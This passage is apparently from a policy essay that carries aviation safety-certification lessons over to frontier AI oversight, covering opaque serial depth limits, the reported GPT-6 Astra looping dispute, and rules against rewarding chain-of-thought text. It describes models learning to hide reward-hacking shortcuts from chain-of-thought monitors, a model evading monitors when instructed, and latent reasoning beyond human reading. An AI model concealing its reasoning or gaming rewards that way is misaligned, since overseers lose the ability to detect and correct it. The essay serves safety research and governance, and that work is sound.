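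Boeing's safety argument depended on the assumption that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds, using a procedure they already knew. Boeing therefore rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Under American certification practice, a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

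Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, and the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the pilots had dealt with mistaken MCAS activations. But the tests did not simulate the sensor failure, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and several other alerts, so the airline crews had to find the cause amid all of these. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

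Van Lamsweerde's warning about expectations of human behaviour also applies to AI oversight. Many oversight plans end with a person who reads an alert and steps in. A developer could test that person with one clear alert at a time and get excellent results, then deploy the system where hundreds of alerts arrive together and most are false.

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to a 2020 report by the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this late change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

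A recorded link from the 0.6-degree limit to the hazard rating would have shown engineers what to reconsider when the limit changed. But it would have helped only if someone had been required to follow it and had the authority to delay the change.

### The flight recorder as an audit requirement

Flight recorders showed investigators what MCAS had done. Regulators require every large airliner, whatever its design, to carry a data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The recorders were therefore useful when MCAS failed, without anyone having to predict the failure. This is an important advantage over requirements that begin with a list of hazards.

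American rules for flight recorders affect an airliner's wiring and layout, so the recorder has to be part of the design. Airliners built since August 2002 must record 88 kinds of data, including the positions of the controls, and keep at least the last 25 hours. The designer has to mount the recorder where it is most likely to survive a crash, connect it to the most reliable power supply, and give the crew a way to check before take-off that it works.

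A good record helps to prevent the next accident only if someone with the power to stop operations acts on it in time. Within a month of the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators had published flight recorder data showing that the left and right angle-of-attack sensors had disagreed by about 20 degrees and that the aircraft had repeatedly trimmed its own nose down. Boeing and the FAA had already warned pilots, but the 737 MAX stayed in service, and the second crash came just over three months after the investigators' report.

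A record can also be lost before anyone saves it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the audio of the incident before anyone switched it off. The US Congress responded by requiring 25 hours on new airliners. How long an AI developer needs to keep logs depends on how long it might take someone to notice that something went wrong, which could be months for subtle sabotage of code.

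### Two adaptations to machine learning

DO-178C relies on people being able to trace a requirement to lines of code, but a trained model's behaviour isn't written in its code. Researchers and regulators have tried to replace this tracing step and keep the rest of the method.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes a process that runs alongside the development of a learned component and produces the evidence for a safety case. Engineers define the component's role in the larger system and write its safety requirements before they assemble the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it.

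For a car that must brake for pedestrians, engineers calculate how much distance the car needs to stop, then derive how reliably the model must detect a pedestrian at that distance, in rain and at dusk as well as in good light. These requirements determine what the training data must contain. If the model has to work at dusk, the team needs enough pictures taken at dusk, and a reviewer can check for them before training starts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied this method to a pedestrian braking system. The full process produces 34 items of safety evidence, even for one component with one job.

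The 2021 method covers offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the method's safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. A requirement that people can read a model's reasoning fits neither category well. To make it fit, a developer could treat the model and its monitor as one component, whose performance is the share of sabotage attempts it catches. But the data requirements would be much harder to derive, because engineers know what a pedestrian at dusk looks like but not what sabotage by a model more capable than any they have tested would look like.

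Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, developers gather evidence about the data and the training process to make up for what they can't learn from the code. EASA wrote in a 2026 paper for aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. The agency expects developers to define requirements, control how they collect and label data, test robustness, track versions, and link all of this to the aircraft's safety assessment.

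EASA's guidance devotes a chapter to explainability. Pilots need explanations they can use during a flight, while engineers and accident investigators need more detail and have more time. Developers should therefore build in ways to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

Regulators are still turning this guidance into rules. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

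The aviation industry is writing its own standard, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee for it in 2019. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication. Reinforcement learning will take longer. A EUROCAE work list gave June 2027 as the target date for a paper on how far the standard falls short for it. Seven years is a reasonable time to spend on an aircraft standard, but developers have released and replaced several generations of frontier models in that time.

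### What carries over to frontier models

The rules for handling changes carry over best to AI training, because nobody needs to understand a model's weights to follow them. When a company modifies previously approved software, the FAA expects it to work out how far the effects reach and which checks to repeat. An AI developer could treat a new reward in week six of a training run the same way. The engineer adding it would report it to whoever is responsible for the assumption that no reward depends on the model's reasoning text, much as aircraft engineers report derived requirements. That person would decide which tests to repeat before the run continued.

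The FAA's conditions for reusing an older development process are also worth copying. The process must have no known deficiencies and must not have changed significantly, and the company must have used it before on software at least as critical. Many frontier developers will want to reuse the previous model's oversight plan. Under these conditions, they could do so only if the new model were no more dangerous than the old one, but it will often be more dangerous.

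Setting the level of rigour by the worst possible failure is harder to transfer to frontier AI. A stall warning has a single, stable purpose, and engineers have learned from decades of accidents how it can fail. A frontier model may draft a letter for one customer and run another's servers. A developer could set levels by use, with light requirements for letters and the strictest ones for unsupervised work on its own training code. This works for safeguards around the model, such as monitors and permissions. But every use shares the same architecture and training rewards, so those have to meet the standard for the most dangerous use the developer allows. If the model proves more capable than expected, the required level rises after the design is fixed. MCAS had a similar problem when its limit rose to 2.5 degrees but its rating stayed the same.

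The greatest loss with frontier models is the ability to trace the finished product back to its requirements. A developer can link a requirement to data, rewards and test results, as AMLAS does, but nobody can pick out a group of weights and name the requirement it serves. Aircraft engineers use this backward check to find functions that nobody asked for. Most of what a frontier model can do falls into this category, and it could include an ability to plan sabotage without writing anything down. Behavioural tests can reveal some of these abilities, but they are weak evidence that a rare one is absent.

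An aircraft maker also needs a certificate from an independent authority before airlines can carry passengers on its aircraft, so it has a strong commercial reason to agree its plans with that authority early. Frontier developers generally need no such permission to start a training run, so a planning review would be a voluntary commitment that no outside body enforces. A developer can still have someone other than the author check the safety case for a run, as DO-178C requires for the most critical work. But the check will be much weaker than the one in DO-178C if that person reports to the manager whose launch date is at risk. Even an independent authority can lack up-to-date information, as the FAA engineers did when they approved MCAS without the current figure.

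## Limits on hidden reasoning in a model's architecture

Nobody certifies a frontier training run, so the requirements a developer sets for itself work best when a design clearly passes or fails them. A limit on how much a model can compute between readable words comes closest to being this clear-cut, because engineers can calculate that amount from the architecture before training.

A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation steps it can perform without passing through readable text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, first defined it precisely. In September 2026 Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, published a version with more specific rules about what counts as readable. Its researchers expanded this version into a paper in November, *An Operationalization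 of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each pass up the stack produces one token, a word or part of a word. A layer can use the results that the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so information moves up the stack and forward along the text, but never back down. The model can only get a result from the top layer to the bottom one by writing it as a token and reading that token on the next pass. A model with 60 layers can therefore do 60 successive rounds of computation before it must write a token.

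Each round can do a lot of work in parallel, but this doesn't help much when every step needs the result of the one before, as is often the case in planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow computations of reasonable size can't solve some planning problems, even if they do a lot in parallel.

Much of Korbak and colleagues' 2025 case for monitoring the chain of thought rests on this bottleneck. They gave two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in writing. On hard enough tasks, it can't finish without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks it may write out of habit, but training could remove the habit, or the model could override it. A limit on depth preserves only the need to write on hard tasks. Even then, the model could leave out the incriminating part, and Korbak and colleagues note that some serious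 harms may not need difficult reasoning.

### How to count the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a model's depth using a concept from complexity theory. They redraw the model as a circuit of simple operations, or gates, each taking at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. This avoids counting layers, which is difficult because engineers don't agree on what a layer is and a new architecture may have nothing that resembles one.

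A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output takes nine steps to run, if operations done at the same time count as one step. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps: it multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps), and applies the function (one step). The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition.

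The same function can have many circuits, so the definition takes the shallowest:

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

Without a limit on size, the shallowest circuit might be a huge table of stored answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits that are too large relative to the model. Redwood sets the maximum at 10²⁶ gates. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth. An upper bound is enough for a requirement, because if it is below the depth limit, the true depth is too.

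To calculate opaque serial depth instead of ordinary depth, engineers mark the points in the circuit where the information is readable and count only the longest path from one such point to the next. A chain of thought can run for thousands of words without increasing opaque serial depth, because the count restarts at every token.

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points the engineers mark. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Testers can check whether people are able to answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, or engineers can look at what training optimised that point to produce. Only the latter is possible before a model exists, and Redwood builds its rules on it. A point counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets four conditions:

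- In pretraining, the model learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The vocabulary hasn't grown since. Virtually every token got its meaning from pretraining or has a plain assigned one, such as "end of text".
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.
- Training doesn't adjust the tokens as if they were internal numbers. Normally the training procedure traces an error back through the layers and nudges every number along the way, but it can't trace the error back through the choice of a word. A design that removed this barrier could push the tokens towards whatever helped the next layer most, with no regard to their meaning.

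These conditions exclude several experimental designs. Meta's COCONUT feeds the model's final internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a word. In "abstract" chain of thought, the model reasons in extra tokens that have no human meaning. Other designs blend several candidate words into a mixture that has no equivalent in ordinary language.

The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer could train one network to turn a model's internal numbers into paragraphs of English, and another to turn the paragraphs back into numbers. Every step of reasoning would then pass through text, but the text would be a code, and reading it as ordinary English would not reveal the reasoning.

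Ordinary reinforcement learning violates none of the conditions, even if it makes the chain of thought unreadable. Redwood deliberately accepted this. The score depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings for use, so a reviewer can calculate it before training starts.

### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

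depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden dimension (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), and S is the sequence length in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the computation is adding long lists of numbers. Adding in pairs halves the list at each step, so 8 numbers take 3 steps and 8,192 take 13.

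Of the 17 steps, about 8 are overhead in each layer. Another 7 come from the layer's attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens and usually works on blocks of 128 numbers that take 7 steps to add. The last 2 come from the layer's other main part, which is usually four times as wide as the hidden dimension.

In a model with 60 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 (2¹³) and a sequence length of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps to the depth, for a total of 5,160. The depth doubles if the model runs all its layers twice before each token, and is a thousand times as great if the model takes 1,000 reasoning steps in its internal state before writing anything.

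| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Same model, looped twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| Same model, looped four times | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
| Same model with 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Making the model wider or its input longer hardly changes the number of steps. Doubling the hidden dimension adds 240 steps, and doubling the sequence length adds 60. Only more layers, loops or latent steps make much difference. Redwood estimates that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, the depth of ordinary transformers will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year. At that rate, looping a model twice is equivalent to more than three years of growth in depth.

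Looping can also allow far more hidden reasoning than the table suggests. In one proposed design, the passes share their stored results, so the first pass on a new token can read what the last pass computed for the previous token. Information can then return to the lower layers without the model writing it out. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth in this design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A reviewer who asks only how many times the model loops would miss this.

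The measured depth also depends on the counting method. Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 by DeepMind's hand count and 1,954 by Redwood's. Redwood's rules let a single gate perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so its researchers can merge several steps into one. The approximation gives 1,976, which is close to Redwood's count. A limit of 3,000 would therefore ban Gemma under DeepMind's count but allow it under Redwood's.

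### Drafting the limit

According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Its researchers don't know the depths of closed models but would be surprised if any were more than twice that. The standard transformer in the example is well below 17,000, and the version with latent reasoning is about 300 times above it. A developer could draft a requirement from these numbers:

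- By Redwood's count, the system's opaque serial depth is at most 17,000 at the longest sequence and the highest number of loops that any customer or employee can select.
- All memory the model keeps between steps, and all messages between copies of it, pass through text that meets the four conditions.
- If the depth is more than 1.5 times that of the developer's previous frontier model, training doesn't start until a named reviewer from outside the design team approves it in writing.
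- Engineers repeat the calculation on the code that the run will use, and again after any change to the architecture.

The 17,000 limit only reflects what people have built so far. Nobody has shown that a model at 16,000 is safe to oversee or that one at 18,000 isn't. The limit separates today's models from latent reasoning very well, but it would let the example model loop three times, for a depth of 15,480, so the draft also limits the size of the jump. I chose the factor of 1.5 as an illustration; it corresponds to about two years of ordinary growth.

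### Checks and costs

Engineers can automate much of the checking. DeepMind has released a program that calculates an upper bound from a network's code in seconds, while a careful hand count can take hours. For the Gemma 3 models, the program's results are about 28 per cent higher than DeepMind's hand counts. Redwood's rules are more permissive than DeepMind's, so a design that passes with the program will normally pass by Redwood's count too, provided engineers mark the same points as readable. Only designs that fail would need a hand count, but these would probably include many frontier designs, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model already scores 14,856 on the program.

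Keeping to the limit could be expensive. Frontier models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years ago, and *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) argues that much deeper models would learn more from the same amount of computation. It reports a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency for small training runs and projects a 3.1-fold gain for runs a million times larger. The projection extends far beyond the paper's experiments, but if it is even roughly right, a developer that keeps to the limit could need several times as much computing power as a competitor that doesn't.

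### What a depth limit leaves out

A model can stay under the limit while its chain of thought turns into gibberish. Redwood considered also requiring the text to remain legible, but leans against it because developers would have a reason to train the text to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning, and because nobody could check the requirement before training. Rules about rewards have to address illegible reasoning separately.

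Developers can also infer little from the limit about what a model can achieve within it. Each step is an elementary operation, and adding up a list of 8,192 numbers takes only 13 steps. Researchers have trained models to do in a single pass reasoning that previously took several written steps, without changing the depth. A developer relying on the limit to expose serious sabotage still has to assume that planning it takes more steps than the limit allows, and nobody knows how many it takes.

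A shallow model trained on a deep model's output might pick up skills it couldn't have learned alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Redwood therefore wants developers to disclose this kind of training. Updates to a model's weights between sessions don't raise its score either, although UK AISI lists them among the ways oversight could weaken.

Groups of agents are a larger gap in a limit on depth. A developer whose models already reason at length in their internal states could let thousands of them exchange those states directly instead of sending text. The depth might hardly change, because the agents work in parallel, but people could no longer read anything the agents told each other. Redwood suggests also tracking the total amount of computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. The draft requirement bans such communication outright, which is simpler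 to check.

The score is sometimes too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, runs a small rescaling routine twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. The routine works on only 16 numbers and contains nothing the model has learned, so no planning could happen there. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition of the score. It is more worried about Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, whose extra depth comes from how it carries information along the text. A developer could reasonably exempt routines like DeepSeek's, but it should write the exemption before calculating the score, because engineers whose design fails will otherwise look for steps to exempt.

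### Redwood's proposals for disclosure

Outsiders can't calculate the depth of a model whose architecture is secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) lists three things companies should do about this.

Companies should regularly report how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning or communication, and have an outside body verify the reports. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the measure because it reveals little else about a design. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. The outside body could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, so it wouldn't have to see the architecture.

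Companies should also share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months and whenever a new method makes a model significantly deeper.

Each company should publish a policy stating which architectures it thinks could hide reasoning, what evidence would persuade it that such a design is acceptable, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood would also like to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to these architectures.

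Interviews are the weak point because they depend on employees who know the design and are willing to contradict their employer. An outsider could instead watch engineers run a depth calculator on the real code, and take away only the final number. None of the three proposals would stop a company from building a very deep model, but they would require it to do so publicly.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

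Redwood published its proposals nine days into a public row about a model whose depth outsiders couldn't check. On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Its source was an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

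Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, said the reported development, if true, might be the worst for AI safety so far. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

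Many critics worried more about Astra's successors than about Astra itself. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) reports that Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, wasn't sure Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He feared that OpenAI would later add many more loops. Others told Kahn that competitors would copy the technique and take it further.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on 2 September that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models nobody could monitor. He said the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single pass, so on Hashim's reading Astra must still write out much of its reasoning. According to a full translation in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), Pachocki also conceded to critics that chain-of-thought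 monitoring was fragile and getting harder, though for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. OpenAI promised extra monitoring for Astra.

The two sides had once agreed on what developers should do. As TNW noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-wrote the 2025 position paper with Korbak and others. The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer with a new architecture that lacked a readable chain of thought "might consider whether to proceed", and should explain its decision if it released the model. But the paper set no minimum level of monitorability, which it listed as an open question. It also warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought might rule out better safety methods. The paper did not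 include Adler's red line, so a company could follow its advice, build the deeper model anyway and explain why.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra could evade its monitors when testers instructed it to, but that the company had seen no hidden messages in ordinary text. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

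| Question | What OpenAI has said | What outsiders report or infer |
|---|---|---|
| How deep is Astra? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4 | Possibly two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, according to Sheffield and colleagues |
| Does it loop? | Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor denies it | Yes, according to The Information's anonymous source |
| Is it harder to monitor? | Yes, substantially | Greenblatt says it seems to solve hard competition mathematics without writing |
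| Why? | Pachocki blames causes other than architecture for the general trend | Redwood thinks greater depth may be a significant cause |

Looping is the least settled of these. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would in effect confirm that it uses looping. But a week later Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, and in November Sheffield and colleagues wrote only that some reporting suggested it.

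Pachocki's figure and The Information's report could both be true. If GPT-4 had the same depth as the 60-layer example, a version looped twice would be twice as deep, at 10,320, and still within a limit of 17,000. Depth may have caused much or very little of Astra's leap in mathematics without written working, since OpenAI's November study also links such gains to lower perplexity. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing the depths of Astra and its predecessor.

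Using GPT-4 as the baseline makes this harder. If OpenAI's previous model had only half the depth of GPT-4, Astra could be four times as deep as its predecessor and still fit Pachocki's description. For this reason, the draft requirement compares each model with the one before it. Under that rule, a fourfold increase would have needed a reviewer's written approval before training began.

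## Rules about what training may reward

A limit on depth can force a model to write out long reasoning, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning is candid. The text depends on the model's training, especially on what the scorer (a program, a person or another model) rewards during reinforcement learning. The usual rule for protecting the reasoning text is that no score may depend on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each broken this rule by accident.

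### How a penalty can hide a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a model on hard programming tasks and gives a point to every program that passes a few tests. The model can earn the point by solving the problem, or by taking a shortcut, such as a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. The developer notices that the reasoning often announces the shortcut, and starts deducting a point whenever it does. In a batch of 100 attempts, with invented numbers, the scores might come out like this:

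| Attempt | Number | Points for tests | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries to solve it and fails | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 54 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only 11 attempts score a point, and in six of them the model took a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. Training makes attempts like those 11 more likely. Shortcuts that the model mentions disappear, as the developer hoped, but unmentioned ones become more common because the scorer can't distinguish them from real solutions. The scores alone can cause this, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

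On easier tasks, real solutions would outnumber shortcuts that the model's reasoning doesn't mention, and a penalty might help. A penalty can also seem to work for a while. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a small model on programming tasks and gave it extra reward when a monitor reading its reasoning saw no cheating. The model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. OpenAI had tried a similar penalty in March 2025 and found that enough of this pressure taught models to hide their intentions.

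OpenAI argued in December 2025 that if a model never loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning, training gives it no incentive to leave things out, and that training then favours whatever reasoning is most useful for reaching a high-scoring answer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, goes further in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train only on the final output and never on any method of detecting misbehaviour, because training on a detection method teaches the model to defeat it.

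### Google's accidental experiment

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The disclosure is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61 per cent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the problem was more than half solved.

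If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left out of the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. The reasoning still mentioned the other 80, so a monitor would have remained useful, though much less useful than the text suggested.

After Google stopped the scorer from seeing the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but one pair of small runs can't show how fast the same thing would happen in a full-sized run.

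### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three accidents that affected Anthropic's main models. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have decided whether to hide the reasoning from scorers. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training.

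Anthropic reported that error, but a separate, much larger one went unnoticed for a long time. It exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In a passage quoted beneath Redwood's post, Anthropic said the error was in three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

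Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, that any team could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. Anthropic also had less reason to protect readable reasoning because its risk reports relied little on it.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, citing as evidence that its models often stated bad intentions openly and that people at the company were reportedly working hard on the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect training on reasoning text, scanned its past runs, and found that it had made the mistake too. It had already released the affected models by then. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reasoning was visible to OpenAI's grader models in 1.5 per cent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

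OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same monitorability score. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, saying this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern.

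The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the graders marked it down each time, that would be only 15 attempts per million. This is too few to move an average, but in a very large run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the exposure had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3 per cent. Outsiders can't estimate this chance more precisely because OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as a commercial secret.

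### Pressure through the final answer

Even if a developer follows the rule and shows its scorers only final answers, training can still change the model's reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so if a scorer marks down answers that admit to a shortcut, training can make such admissions rarer in the reasoning too. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so if candid reasoning tends to lead to answers that score badly, training will make candid reasoning less common.

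Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects this matters more for Anthropic's models than the accidents did, because the models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers. He thinks their reasoning reveals much less than that of OpenAI's models.

Reasoning can also become misleading when the scorer neither rewards nor penalises candour. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on hard mathematics problems with a flawed scoring program that accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. No scorer read the reasoning. The model learned to write plausible working, including correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. The same happened when a model translated mathematical statements into a formal language and the program checked only that the result was valid code.

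The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the prompts for the mathematics problems hinted at the flaw. The shortcuts also needed no intermediate steps, so the models never had to write them out. Still, the results show that written reasoning can stop explaining the answer when the score depends only on the answer. In both cases, a judge model gave the reasoning almost full marks for legibility, but on a scale of 0 to 4 it gave only 2.1 and 1.0 for how fully the reasoning accounted for the answer. A developer who checked only whether the text was readable would have missed the problem.

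The follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Hadida and colleagues in which concealment learned this way carried over to tasks the model hadn't trained on. OpenAI found in November that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. A model can also learn concealment from an earlier model by training on its output. For these reasons, Redwood's reviewer warned company staff and campaigners against focusing too much on the ban.

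### Checking that a run obeys the rule

Anthropic's larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the scorers received. If a fault affects a fraction p of attempts, the chance that none of n random samples contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of attempts affected | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 99% chance of finding it |
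|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | 0.02% | 56 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | 305 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 99% | about 46,000 |

The calculation assumes that whoever reads the samples knows reasoning text shouldn't be there, and people at Anthropic may not have known this. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

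A program can look for rarer faults by replacing the reasoning in finished attempts with different text, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring them again. If the score changes by more than the scorer's usual variation, the scorer is using the reasoning. Engineers should run this test separately on every type of training task, because a fault in one type may be almost invisible in a random sample of the whole run.

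The swap can miss a grader that sees the reasoning and mostly ignores it, as OpenAI's graders seem to have done. The rule should therefore cover what a scorer can read, whether or not the text affects the score. A developer could write it like this:

- The training system removes the reasoning from each attempt before a scorer receives it, and logs exactly what the scorer received.
- A program searches these logs for reasoning text throughout the run and reports any it finds to a named person outside the team that wrote the reward.
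- Each new type of task passes the swap test before it joins the run.
- Before the full run, engineers do a trial run on tasks with known shortcuts that a program can detect without reading the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention must not rise by more than a margin fixed in advance.
- Any score that depends on the reasoning, even on its length, needs a written exception.

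Only the trial run could reveal pressure through the final answer, because in that case no scorer reads anything forbidden. But the trial has to run long enough. If Anwar and colleagues had stopped their programming experiment after 300 steps, they would have seen only that the model was cheating less.

### The industry norm and its exceptions

The industry's version of the rule is much looser. In its January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers, "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" It also advises them, where appropriate, to train chains of thought only to improve outputs and actions. It declines to recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, because publishing it would give them a reason to clean it up.

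The brief says that other considerations may override this advice. Its example is process supervision, in which a scorer marks the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. This may make a model safer, and the Forum allows that future research may favour it even if it makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but an engineer can't check a training run against "all else equal", and a developer could deliberately score the reasoning and still claim to have followed the norm.

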